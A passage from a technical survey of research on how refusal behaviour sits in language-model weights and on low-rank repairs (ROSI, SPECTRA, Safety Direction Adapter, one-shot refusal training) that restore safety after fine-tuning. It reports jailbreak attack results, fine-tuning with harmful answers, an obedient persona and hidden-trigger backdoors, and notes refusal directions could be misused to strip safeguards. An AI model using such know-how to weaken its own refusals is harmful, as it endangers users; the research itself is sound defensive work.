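The best evidence for isolation comes from an experiment by Zhou and colleagues. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a jailbreak dataset to make it safer, then added only the projected part of the weight change to the original model. They call their safety measure a refusal rate, but it comes from Llama-Guard-3-8B, which classifies replies as safe or unsafe. BBH tests reasoning, IFEval tests instruction following and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

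| Model | Safe replies to jailbreaks | BBH | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81% | 68.3 | 81.7 | 82.8 |
| After safety training | 92% | 20.0 | 35.0 | 81.0 |
| Original plus projected change | 92% | 68.5 | 81.9 | 84.5 |

The projected change produced the full safety gain without the large losses in reasoning and instruction following, and a LoRA version of the experiment gave similar results. This is good evidence that part of a safety update can be enough, but weaker evidence that the part lies in a special subspace, because Zhou and colleagues did not test a random subspace of the same size or a scaled-down version of the whole update. They compared their method with DARE, which drops the changes to randomly chosen weights, but DARE left most of the harm to capability in place, so it cannot replace either control. They also did not measure over-refusal.

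The claim that the safety subspace is stable rests on experiments that restored safety after fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning on medical questions, only 11 per cent of the Llama model's replies to AdvBench requests were safe. Adding the projected safety vector raised this to 99 per cent and lowered the similarity of the model's medical answers to the reference answers only from 0.44 to 0.42. Adding the entire safety vector raised safe replies to 91 per cent but lowered the similarity to 0.18. A repair computed without reference to the medical fine-tuning therefore still works afterwards, but Zhou and colleagues did not compare the subspace before and after fine-tuning. Their proof that the safety subspace excludes harm to general capability also assumes that the component that harms capability has no effect on safety.

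### Four tests for a distinct safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) make the main case against a separate safety subspace in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They tested Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B, and Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. They built their candidate subspaces from the largest output directions of the weight change between a pretrained model and its aligned version. For the two Llama models, they also used the weight change from fine-tuning the pretrained model on question-and-answer pairs labelled safe.

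In the first test, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned models separately on mathematics and on harmful data, and projected each new update onto a candidate subspace. The subspace captured no more energy from either update than random subspaces of the same size, whereas a subspace specific to safety should have captured more of the harmful update. In both cases, the energy the candidate subspace captured affected behaviour more than the energy captured by random subspaces, so they concluded that it contains directions to which the model is sensitive in general.

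However, their results show unequal effects. The table gives the percentage of the full change in behaviour that remained after projection onto half of the available directions. These percentages are calculated from their GSM8K mathematics scores and a judge model's harmfulness scores on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Model | Mathematics, alignment subspace | Mathematics, random subspace | Harmfulness, alignment subspace | Harmfulness, random subspace |
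|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |
| Llama-2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |

The alignment subspace's advantage over a random one was larger for harmfulness than for mathematics in every model except the smallest. The mathematics figures are rough because the scores have only two decimal places and some changes are small. Still, the table is more consistent with safety and capability sharing the subspace unequally than with the subspace having no particular connection to safety.

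The second test mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the candidate directions from the resulting update. Both harmfulness and the mathematics score fell. If these directions carried the harm, removing them should have made the model safer without lowering its mathematics score. In additional tests on two Qwen models, general knowledge stayed stable and there was little over-refusal, so harmfulness did not fall simply because the model was broken or refused everything.

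The third test compared the updates directly, using the overlap measure. The harmful update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the alignment update, even though it partly reverses the alignment update. The harmful and mathematics updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, which might explain part of their similarity. That cannot explain why, in the models trained on safe answers, the mathematics update overlapped most with the safety update that preceded it.

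Those safety-trained models were not very safe, though. Training on safe answers lowered Llama-2 7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the official chat version scored 1.74. An update that produces so little refusal is a poor place to look for a refusal subspace. The official alignment update is also a poor place to look, because it includes everything else the model learned from instruction training. A cleaner test would use an update that comes only from training on refusals, such as the change from the original model to RealSafe-R1-7B.

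In the fourth test, Ponkshe and colleagues examined activations instead of weights, comparing the subspaces occupied by activations on mathematics problems and on two sets of harmful prompts. The subspaces for the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics subspace, so the researchers concluded that harmful prompts have no distinct subspace.

This conclusion is consistent with the harmfulness directions found in earlier studies, because two sets of activations can overlap fully in the subspaces they span and still be separable. In the earlier worked example, the harmful activations were (4, 6) and (6, 4) and the harmless ones were (1, 2) and (3, 0). Each pair spans the whole plane, so their overlap is 1, but a threshold along the difference in means separates them perfectly. In a real model too, two sets of activations can vary along the same directions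 and differ only in their average position along one of them.

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a vector can control refusal at a particular layer of a particular model. They reject the stronger claim that a small, stable subspace encodes safety uniquely, so that a developer could edit it without affecting anything else.

### Low-rank, stable and isolated

Studies from 2026 suggest that low rank, stability and isolation are separate properties. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the safety gradient, the direction in which safety training would move the weights, lies in a low-rank subspace, while the gradients for tasks such as mathematics and coding spread over many dimensions. It also describes the two subspaces as conflicting. Gradients at right angles would not conflict, so low rank does not guarantee isolation.

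The subspace's stability is also doubtful. *SafeAnchor* (2026) finds that a few directions account for most of the safety-relevant variation in a LoRA adapter's parameters, but its method recalculates them as the model learns new tasks. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) periodically updates its estimate of the general-capability subspace because the geometry can change during training. If Zhou and colleagues' subspace were completely stable, a single estimate should be enough, though the updates could also be a precaution.

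*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) instead examines whether different safety datasets lead to the same region of the weights, a property it calls convergent identifiability. Gu and colleagues' 60 per cent agreement partly fails this standard. Their new directions still worked almost as well, so a method may find useful directions without finding a unique set.

Failing to find a safety subspace does not prove that none exists. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues that the usual representation mixes many concepts in the same directions, so a direct search for a safety subspace always leaves some error. In its mathematical model, the error can become arbitrarily small if the search uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent activations using a large set of features, only a few of which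 are active at a time. Whether this result applies to real networks depends on how well the mathematical model describes them.

The largest directions may also be the wrong ones to test. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that the dominant direction of change in activations during fine-tuning pointed mainly towards features incidental to the task. In layer 7, this direction accounted for 68 to 79 per cent of the variation in the change on three ordinary tasks. If safety training behaves similarly, Ponkshe and colleagues' method of ranking directions by size could put incidental changes first and miss a smaller component that controls refusal.

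*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) interprets existing evidence as showing that safety is spread over many directions and entangled with general learning. It therefore tries to separate the two by rewriting the weights in terms of safety-critical and task-adaptive components.

### Shared outputs and separate inputs

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a filtered update is sufficient to restore safety, while Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether a subspace affects only safety. A subspace can be sufficient to restore safety and still affect other behaviour.

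A more basic mismatch for a rank-one adapter is that Wei et al., Gu et al., Zhou et al. and Ponkshe et al. all define their weight subspaces by output directions (the u vectors), while Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory makes its assumption about input directions (the v vectors). Their theorems do not require the outputs to be separate.

Suppose refusal uses the output direction (1, 0, 0) and mathematics uses (0.8, 0.6, 0), so their overlap is 0.8² = 0.64. For an input x, a rank-one update adds α b (a·x), with b along the refusal direction. If a is orthogonal to every mathematics input, the update is zero on mathematics, and the shared output direction does no damage. Even if refusal and mathematics had orthogonal outputs, the update would still interfere if a responded to mathematics problems, because the model would begin to refuse them.

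This also affects how to interpret the accuracy loss that Wei and colleagues saw when they disabled the strongest safety direction. Removing an output direction affects every input that uses it, whereas a conditional update adds to the direction only when the input aligns with the update's input vector. The model can therefore depend on a direction for ordinary language without losing accuracy when an update adds to it on harmful prompts.

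A direct test would measure a·x for each of the sixteen updates in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's smallest adapter, on harmful requests, mathematics problems and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The closest existing evidence is Jain and colleagues' finding that, in their small models, the weight change from safety training hardly affected safe inputs.

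## Writing a refusal direction into the weights without training

A developer can calculate both vectors of a rank-one update instead of training them by gradient descent. A refusal direction is a vector in the residual stream, so it can serve as the output vector b for updates to the two matrices in each layer that write to that stream, the attention output projection and the MLP down projection. The input vector a determines how strongly the update responds to each prompt. Three methods calculate a by formula, and the formulas differ in how much they depend on the harmfulness of prompts.

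### Three formulas for the input vector

The simplest method is Rank-One Safety Injection, or ROSI. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, use difference in means on 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to get a refusal direction ŝ of unit length. They then change each matrix W to

W′ = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ

where w̄ is the average of the rows of W and α sets the strength. For an input x, the output becomes

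W′x = Wx + α ŝ (w̄·x)

Each entry of Wx is the dot product of one row of W with x, so w̄·x is the average entry of Wx. The method pushes the output towards refusal in proportion to this average, which has no obvious connection with harm. Suppose the refusal direction ŝ is (0.6, 0.8). The outputs (10, −6) and (0, 4) both have an average entry of 2, so they receive the same push, although (0, 4) already lies further along ŝ (3.2 compared with 1.2). If the average entry is negative, a positive α pushes the output away from refusal.

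Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, use the refusal direction on both sides of the update. With v as a refusal direction of unit length, they add

ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

If h = Wx is the original output, the new output is h + λ (v·h) v. The update therefore multiplies the component of h along v by 1 + λ. With λ = 0.2 and v = (0.6, 0.8), the component of (0, 4) along v rises from 3.2 to 3.84, and that of (10, −6) rises from 1.2 to 1.44. Outputs that lie further along the refusal direction change more. The update has no effect on a matrix that writes nothing along v, and it makes a negative component more negative.

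Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, add a filter to this formula. Their method, SPECTRA, runs the fine-tuned model on harmful prompts and collects the inputs to W as the columns of a matrix X. It applies singular value decomposition to the outputs WX and keeps the ρ largest output directions as the columns of U. The matrix Π = UUᵀ then projects any output onto those directions. Of all matrices with rank ρ or less, ΠW best reproduces what W does to these harmful inputs. SPECTRA uses it in place of W inside the update:

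W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

Multiplying by x gives

W′x = h + α (r·Πh) r

The push now depends only on the part of h that lies in the directions harmful prompts use most. Let r = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose those prompts produce outputs along (0, 1), so that Π keeps the second entry and sets the first to zero. An output of (0, 5) from a harmful prompt gives r·Πh = 4. An output of (5, 0) from a harmless prompt gives 0, but would give 3 without the filter. The update has rank one for any ρ because r is its only output direction.

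| Method | Size of the push, with h = Wx | Where it writes |
|---|---|---|
| ROSI | α × average entry of h | Every matrix that writes to the residual stream |
| Safety Direction Adapter | λ (v·h) | Attention output and MLP down projection in every layer |
| SPECTRA | α (r·Πh) | At most the same two matrices, in one layer |

The actual filter is much less strict than in this example. Chhabra and colleagues kept 2,096 of 4,096 output directions for the medical and finance versions of Llama-2, and 3,096 for the legal version. Harmless text probably uses many of these directions too, so much of the selectivity may come from r itself, since harmful prompts tend to produce outputs further along it. Chhabra and colleagues divided the average size of r·Πh on harmful prompts by its average size on harmless ones. At the last prompt token, this ratio showed strong selectivity when r came from the original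 aligned model. They do not report the same ratio without Π, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

### Strengthening aligned models

Abu Shairah and colleagues applied ROSI to nine aligned chat models. Their "harm refusal" rate is really the share of replies to 550 harmful instructions that Llama Guard 3 rated safe. They also measured how many of 512 ordinary instructions each model answered and how often prompts from WildJailbreak succeeded. All figures are percentages, measured before and after ROSI.

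| Model | Safe replies | Ordinary instructions answered | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 98.4 → 99.8 | 99.4 → 99.0 | 42.3 → 8.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.8 → 100.0 | 98.8 → 99.8 | 3.5 → 0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 → 99.1 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 14.8 → 1.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5 → 92.7 | 99.2 → 95.9 | 18.7 → 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 98.6 → 91.4 | 91.8 → 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89.8 → 99.6 | 99.6 → 98.6 | 93.7 → 61.5 |
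| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.0 | 90.7 → 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.9 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.4 | 81.2 → 43.9 |
| Yi-6B | 81.3 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 97.7 | 89.4 → 44.6 |

Nearly all the models gave safe replies to almost every plain request afterwards, but jailbreaks still succeeded 37 to 62 per cent of the time against the Qwen and Yi models. Over-refusal increased only slightly, except in the two smallest models.

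General capability also held up on average. Across six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, the mean score moved by less than one point in eight of the nine models. But TruthfulQA scores rose in all nine models, while scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell in seven, by up to 4.4 points. One possible reason is that a push towards refusal also makes the answer "no" more likely, but Abu Shairah and colleagues did not test this. They also did not test mathematics or programming.

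Because ROSI's input vector contains so little information about harm, its success depends heavily on the output direction. An experiment with the Dolphin models, which their developers had fine-tuned to answer everything, shows that this direction matters. These models rarely refuse, so harmful and harmless prompts produce similar activations. Abu Shairah and colleagues therefore added an instruction to refuse harmful requests while they computed the direction, and removed it for the test. Safe replies from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen version rose from 50 to 86 per cent. When they computed the direction without the instruction, safe replies fell from 50 to 34 per cent, and two of the other three models also became less safe. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version had the best result, with 100 per cent safe replies to plain requests, but 83 per cent of the WildJailbreak prompts still succeeded.

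Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B have residual streams of the same width, so a refusal direction from one can be used in the other. With the 32B model's direction, the 14B model complied with 34.5 per cent of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 43.9 per cent with its own. This is hard to explain because there is no general reason to expect separately trained models to represent refusal along the same coordinates. Han and Takahashi, for example, found a cosine of about −0.05 between the refusal directions of a Llama and a Qwen model. The two Qwen2.5 models may have similar refusal directions, or ROSI may work with a wide range of directions. A test with random vectors would help decide between these explanations, but Abu Shairah and colleagues do not report one.

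### Repairing a fine-tuned model

ROSI helped much less when a model's safety had already declined. Abu Shairah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, and its share of safe replies fell from 99.8 to 82.7 per cent. Applying ROSI afterwards raised the share only to 85.5 per cent, whereas it was 98.6 per cent for a model that received ROSI before the same fine-tuning. They suggest that a rank-one update cannot easily recover a safety representation once fine-tuning has disrupted it.

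Chhabra and colleagues' experiments suggest a narrower explanation, that the fine-tuned model is a poor source for the direction. They took a version of Llama-2-7B-chat fine-tuned on medical text and tried directions from both the original and the fine-tuned model, without the filter. In their most informative test, GCG, an automated search for text that defeats a model's refusals, succeeded 31 per cent of the time against the unrepaired model. At layer 13, the original model's direction reduced this to 4 per cent, while the fine-tuned model's direction reduced it only to 25 per cent.

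The layer also seemed to matter. When the original model's direction was written into layer 14 instead of layer 13, GCG succeeded 20 per cent of the time, a surprisingly large difference for adjacent layers. Some of the difference may be due to luck, because GCG runs a new search against each model.

They then asked where the fine-tuned model had lost its refusal signal. Let W₁ and x₁ be an output matrix and its input in the original model, and W₂ and x₂ their counterparts in the fine-tuned one. The loss along r splits into two parts:

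r·W₁x₁ − r·W₂x₂ = r·(W₁ − W₂)x₂ + r·W₁(x₁ − x₂)

The term with W₁ − W₂ is the loss from changed weights in that layer, and the term with x₁ − x₂ is the loss from changed inputs. On 200 harmful prompts, the combined attention and MLP output of layer 13 was about a quarter smaller along the refusal direction than before. Almost all of this loss came from a weaker signal from earlier layers rather than from changes to layer 13's own weights.

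SPECTRA therefore strengthens refusal at a layer where fine-tuning had hardly damaged it. It compensates for changes elsewhere without undoing them, so a successful repair does not show where the damage was. The measurement covers a single model, and other fine-tuned models may lose refusal differently.

Chhabra and colleagues tested the full method on five publicly available fine-tuned models. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after the repair. GCG, GPTFuzz and TAP search automatically for jailbreak prompts, and "altered decoding" changes how the program samples the reply. The domain prompts are harmful requests about medicine, law or finance.

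| Model | GCG | Altered decoding | GPTFuzz | TAP | Domain prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medical | 31 → 6 | 18.4 → 9.6 | 8.8 → 0 | 22 → 0 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama-2, law | 66 → 43 | 29.6 → 23.2 | 15 → 13 | 58 → 0 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
| Llama-2, finance | 62 → 47 | 29.0 → 29.0 | 7.8 → 7.8 | 28 → 0 | 8.5 → 7.1 |
| Gemma-2, medical | 36 → 0 | 9.4 → 5.6 | 68.6 → 7 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 |
| Gemma-2, finance | 66 → 1 | 49.2 → 16 | 64.7 → 0 | 8 → 10 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

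The two Gemma models improved the most. SPECTRA worked less well on the finance version of Llama-2, where two of the attacks succeeded exactly as often as before and the improvement on domain prompts was two replies out of 142. All three Llama models had already resisted every plain harmful request in the general test set, so SPECTRA mainly improved their resistance to jailbreaks. The finance version of Gemma was the only model that often complied with plain harmful requests before the repair, and its compliance rate fell from 21 per cent to zero.

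Chhabra and colleagues chose α, ρ and the layer separately for each model. The attention strength was 0.07 to 0.1 in the Llama models and 0.01 in the Gemma models. Their formula does not normalise r. If their implementation doesn't either, the actual strength is α times the squared length of r, so values of α are not comparable between models. They describe the tuning as mild but do not say which prompts guided it. If they used the test attacks, the results are somewhat optimistic.

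General capability changed little in four of the models, whose average scores on five tests changed by between −0.8 and +1.1 points. The finance version of Gemma lost 2 points on average, including a fall from 91 to 86 on BoolQ. Scores on medical, legal and financial knowledge rose or fell by about 3 points or less. The general tests cannot detect over-refusal. The software scores a model by the probabilities it assigns to preset answers, so the model loses no marks even if it would refuse the same question in conversation.

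### The false-refusal comparison

Chhabra and colleagues measured over-refusal separately, on 1,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The refusal rate rose by an average of 0.2 percentage points across the five models. The largest increase was 1.3 points, in the finance version of Gemma. ROSI raised the rate by 7.5 points on the same models. SafeMERGE, which merges selected layers with those of a safer model, raised it by 15 points, and three methods that use steering vectors raised it by 20 to 94 points.

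Using Alpaca instructions, Chhabra and colleagues found that ROSI added 7 to 10 percentage points of false refusals to three fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B-chat. This is much worse than the result reported by ROSI's developers, Abu Shairah and colleagues, who also used Alpaca instructions and found that ROSI slightly increased the share that Llama-2-7B-chat answered. ROSI may affect fine-tuned models differently, or Chhabra and colleagues may have run it at a higher strength. They do not state the strength they used.

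The comparison also omits how much safety each rival method provided. A method can always avoid false refusals by strengthening refusal less. The false refusal rate of the finance version of Llama-2 rose by only 0.1 points, but the repair had no effect on two of the attacks. A fairer comparison would adjust the methods so that they all stopped the same share of attacks, then count false refusals.

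The test prompts also make the result less informative. Most Alpaca instructions are far from dangerous, and Chhabra and colleagues used Alpaca prompts as the harmless examples when they computed the refusal direction. Their figures are good evidence that the repaired models remain usable for ordinary requests, but little evidence about harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest.

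### One patch for a family of models

SPECTRA needs new settings for every fine-tuned model. Han and Takahashi wanted a patch that a developer could compute once from an aligned base model and load into any model fine-tuned from that base. They stored the update in the standard LoRA format, so developers can attach or remove it like any other adapter.

Their main version computes a separate direction for each layer and uses it to update that layer's attention output and MLP down projections. In a 16-layer model such as Llama-3.2-1B, this makes 32 rank-one updates. They set λ to 0.2 for the small models and 0.4 for the large ones, and did not tune it on the test prompts.

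The patch was tested on third-party models from Hugging Face, including models for programming and tool calling and some whose developers had deliberately weakened their refusals. Fifteen benchmarks supplied four scores from 0 to 100, where higher is always better: safety, resistance to cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless requests (the over-refusal score) and general capability. About 60 per cent of each benchmark's prompts were available for computing directions, and the rest were used for testing. The results therefore show that the patch works on new prompts from the same benchmarks, but not whether it works on new kinds of prompt.

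The table shows the average change in points after the patch.

| Base model | Fine-tuned models | Safety | Cyber | Over-refusal score | General | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

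In the Llama-3.2-1B group, fine-tuning had lowered the safety score by an average of 4.9 points, and the patch raised it by more than that. The average of the four scores recovered only about 55 per cent of its loss. One of the eight models, the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B, is not a fine-tuned version of the aligned base. It gained 6.1 points on the four-score average, and without it the group's gain falls from 2.3 points to about 1.8.

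The fine-tuned models in the Qwen3-1.7B group were about as safe as the base but had lost 20 points on the over-refusal score, because they refused far more harmless requests. A patch that pushes towards refusal cannot correct that, and it lowered the score by another 1.9 points. In the two groups of larger models, scores for safety and cyber misuse improved, but over-refusal became clearly worse, and the average barely changed.

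The general capability score is a weak check in the small models. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored only 16.9 before fine-tuning or patching. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured 46.0 for the same model on MMLU, one of the two tests used to calculate that score. A score this low leaves little room to detect lost ability, so the 0.0 in the table does not show that the patch preserves capability.

Han and Takahashi also tried a crude control, a vector that averages activations over all the prompts without subtracting harmless from harmful ones. Writing this vector into every layer of the Llama-3.2-1B models raised the four-score average by 2.1 points, almost as much as the main version did. But it improved safety by only 2.0 points, compared with 8.5 for the main version, so the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts mattered for safety in these models. For Qwen3-1.7B, the same kind of control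 improved safety by 5.5 points, more than the main version's 3.5, but greatly reduced general capability. The evidence that the safety gain depends on a specific refusal direction is therefore stronger for the Llama models than for the Qwen ones.

### Models that got worse

The group averages hide wide differences between models. In the Llama-3.2-1B group, the same patch raised one model's four-score average by 6.5 points and lowered three others' by 1.1 to 2.0. Two of those three, the Russian-developed Vikhr-Instruct and a model for assessing cyber threats, had scored higher overall than the aligned base before the patch, so they had less to recover. Across all four groups, seven of the 20 models ended with a lower average.

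Han and Takahashi tried to predict this from the angle between the refusal directions of the base and fine-tuned models. In the Llama-3.2-1B group, the cosine ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 but did not reliably predict which models would benefit. The model with a cosine of 0.18 gained the most, while Vikhr-Instruct, at 0.98, got worse.

The choice of harmless prompts used to compute the direction had a clearer effect. The main version draws them from the over-refusal and capability benchmarks, and subtracting their average activation may push the model away from the states in which it answers such prompts. When Han and Takahashi used Alpaca instructions instead, the patch's effect on Vikhr-Instruct's over-refusal score changed from −4.8 to +1.2 points. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on harmful data, the effect changed from −4.2 to +4.5, although the safety gain shrank from 4.6 to 1.6. They chose these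 two models because the original patch had worked poorly on them, so a second attempt might have looked better by chance, but the change is large enough to be worth testing on the other models.

### SafetyLock and RESTA

Han and Takahashi also compared their patch with two earlier repairs that are reusable across many fine-tuned models. RESTA adds a full-rank safety vector to the weights. SafetyLock (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*) modifies attention heads, the parallel units in each attention step. Zhu and colleagues train a classifier on every head's activations to distinguish safe from unsafe responses, and select the heads where it is most accurate (24 in Llama-3-8B). For each selected head, they subtract the average activation on unsafe responses from the average on safe ones. They add a multiple of this difference at every token while the model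 runs, or store it permanently as a bias, a constant that the layer adds to its output.

Zhu and colleagues reported that SafetyLock cut the success rate of harmful requests against fine-tuned models from 54.24 to 0.03 per cent, while the response rate to ordinary requests fell only from 99.4 to 98.1 per cent. Han and Takahashi got worse results when they applied SafetyLock to the eight Llama-3.2-1B models. The figures are changes in points, and higher scores are again better.

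| Repair | Safety | Cyber | Over-refusal score | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |

SafetyLock adds the same vectors whatever the prompt, which probably explains much of its over-refusal. The change the Safety Direction Adapter makes varies with what each layer already writes along the refusal direction. But Han and Takahashi used SafetyLock at only one strength, and Zhu and colleagues had developed it on models with 8 to 123 billion parameters, so a weaker setting might have suited the small models better. RESTA matched the adapter on average and did better on over-refusal, so the comparison does not show that a rank-one update is better than a full-rank one.

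### How reliable the judges are

Three language models judged each response, and all these scores use the majority verdict. The judges were unanimous on only 22.4 per cent of 275,966 items. If each had chosen between two labels at random, they would have been unanimous on about 25 per cent. The comparison is rough, since some benchmarks may allow more than two labels, but it suggests that the judges often applied different standards.

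Random mistakes by the judges would mostly make a real improvement look smaller. Systematic differences between judges are more serious, because a patch could change the style of an answer in a way that one judge prefers. Han and Takahashi found signs of this when they scored the same responses with each judge separately. In the small models, the average change in safety could be positive or negative depending on the judge. The sign also switched with one judge in the Llama-3.1-8B group, while the gain for Qwen3.5-27B stayed positive with all three.

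Some majority labels also conflict with the responses themselves. In one case, the judges counted an attack as successful although the response began by apologising and declining to help. Han and Takahashi therefore treat the sizes of their gains as indicative only. They also warn that others could misuse published refusal directions to weaken safeguards, and recommend controlled release.

### Where the updates write

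One of ROSI's results appears to support updating the middle third of the network. In Yi-6B and Qwen2.5-3B, Abu Shairah and colleagues updated a block of layers centred on the layer that had supplied the direction, and widened the block step by step. Updating one layer helped only modestly. The gains levelled off once the block covered 30 to 40 per cent of the network, close to the share that Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained.

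However, randomly chosen sets of layers showed a similar trend on average. Results varied widely between sets, and updating one random half of Yi-6B's layers made 100 per cent of its replies safe. Position therefore had some influence, but the number of updated layers seems to explain much of the improvement. Small shifts along the same direction add up in the residual stream wherever they enter it, provided later layers can still act on the total.

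The Safety Direction Adapter writes to both attention and MLP outputs in every layer, so it does not support the claim that refusal is located in the middle MLP layers. Han and Takahashi did not test the MLP updates alone or the middle layers alone, so their results cannot show which updates mattered.

SPECTRA is more selective because it changes only one layer. In the Llama-2 models this was layer 12 or 13 of 32, inside the middle third. In the Gemma models it was layer 21 of 42 for the medical version and layer 31, past the middle third, for the finance version. Chhabra and colleagues also set the MLP strength to zero in both Gemma models, so the largest improvements in their study came from one rank-one update to an attention matrix, with no change to any MLP.

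ROSI, the Safety Direction Adapter and, in its Llama models, SPECTRA all write to the down projection. None of them changes the up projection, although Xue and Mirzasoleiman found it the best MLP matrix to train and the down projection the worst. These results are compatible. A rank-one update to the down projection can write only along one fixed output vector, which may be a handicap in training but suits a developer who has already measured the refusal direction and wants to add only that direction.

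## Restoring refusals with one example or a few adapted layers

ROSI raised a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat's share of safe replies by less than three points, but a small amount of training can do much better. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, repaired fine-tuned models by training them on a single refusal. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, trained LoRA adapters in every fifth layer of reasoning models, a method they call SafeReAct. Both groups' explanations of why so little training is enough are less convincing than their results.

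### Choosing the example

Zhang, He and colleagues start with an aligned model θ₀ and a fine-tuned version θ* that has become unsafe. They look for a training example that makes θ* respond to harmful requests as θ₀ did, without changing how it performs its new task. They can judge a candidate only by training on it, so the search has two levels.

Let w be a list of zeros and ones that marks which candidates to use. The inner level trains on the marked examples:

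θ(w) = the weights reached from θ* by minimising −Σᵢ wᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The outer level chooses w to minimise

D_harm(θ₀, θ(w)) + D_task(θ*, θ(w)) + λ‖w‖²

Each D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge. The first compares the repaired model with the aligned one on harmful prompts, and the second with the fine-tuned one on task prompts. The last term is constant once the number of examples is fixed, so it matters only if the search allows fractional values of w.

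The candidates were 256 harmful requests in 11 categories, with refusals written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. The search selected a question about bypassing system security checks, paired with a two-sentence refusal. Training ran for ten epochs, so a single example gave ten updates. OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so the repair of GPT-4.1 used ten.

The choice of example mattered less than one would expect from the elaborate search for it. In one test, harmful fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's unsafe rate to 95.2 per cent. Each of three refusals of general requests cut the rate to 0.3 per cent or less, and even the least effective example, a refusal to write malware, cut it to 16.4 per cent.

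### Safety and task scores

The table shows unsafe rates on 330 harmful prompts after fine-tuning and then after the repair. The first row gives the original aligned model's rate.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| 100 harmful answers | 95.5 → 0.0 | 98.5 → 16.4 | 98.8 → 10.0 |
| 1,000 harmful answers | 99.4 → 0.0 | 100 → 17.0 | 100 → 10.6 |
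| An "absolutely obedient" persona | 84.5 → 0.0 | 81.8 → 15.5 | 90.3 → 9.7 |
| Harmful answers tied to a hidden trigger | 92.7 → 0.0 | 82.4 → 18.2 | 92.7 → 10.6 |
| School mathematics only | 7.6 → 0.0 | 29.4 → 16.4 | 14.5 → 9.1 |
| School mathematics and 100 harmful answers | 93.6 → 0.0 | 97.0 → 17.3 | 96.4 → 10.0 |

The repair also worked when the fine-tuning data included a harmful answer to the same question the repair taught the model to refuse. Scores on the tasks the models had just learned (mathematics, database queries and dialogue summaries) fell by at most 0.3 points. General knowledge and conversation scores, which Zhang, He and colleagues measured on Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-4.1, hardly changed.

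In every row, the repaired models are safer than the original aligned ones, so some of the improvement from the example must come from new learning, not just from undoing the fine-tuning.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement consists of refusals. In a further test, the search picked an example from another dataset. In this example, someone asks to hear something bad and is told that the model doesn't understand the question. The reply does not refuse the request as harmful, yet training on it reduced Mistral's unsafe rate from 98.5 to 19.6 per cent and Llama-3.1's to zero. Zhang, He and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the refusal matters rather than its wording, but this result suggests that learning to deflect may be enough.

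They did not run an over-refusal benchmark, although the conversation scores make blanket refusal unlikely. Adding more safety examples made the model only slightly safer and noticeably lowered the task score. Repair may also reduce usefulness more with other training methods. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) found that direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, generally restored safety best but made the models less useful.

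### The rank of one example's gradient

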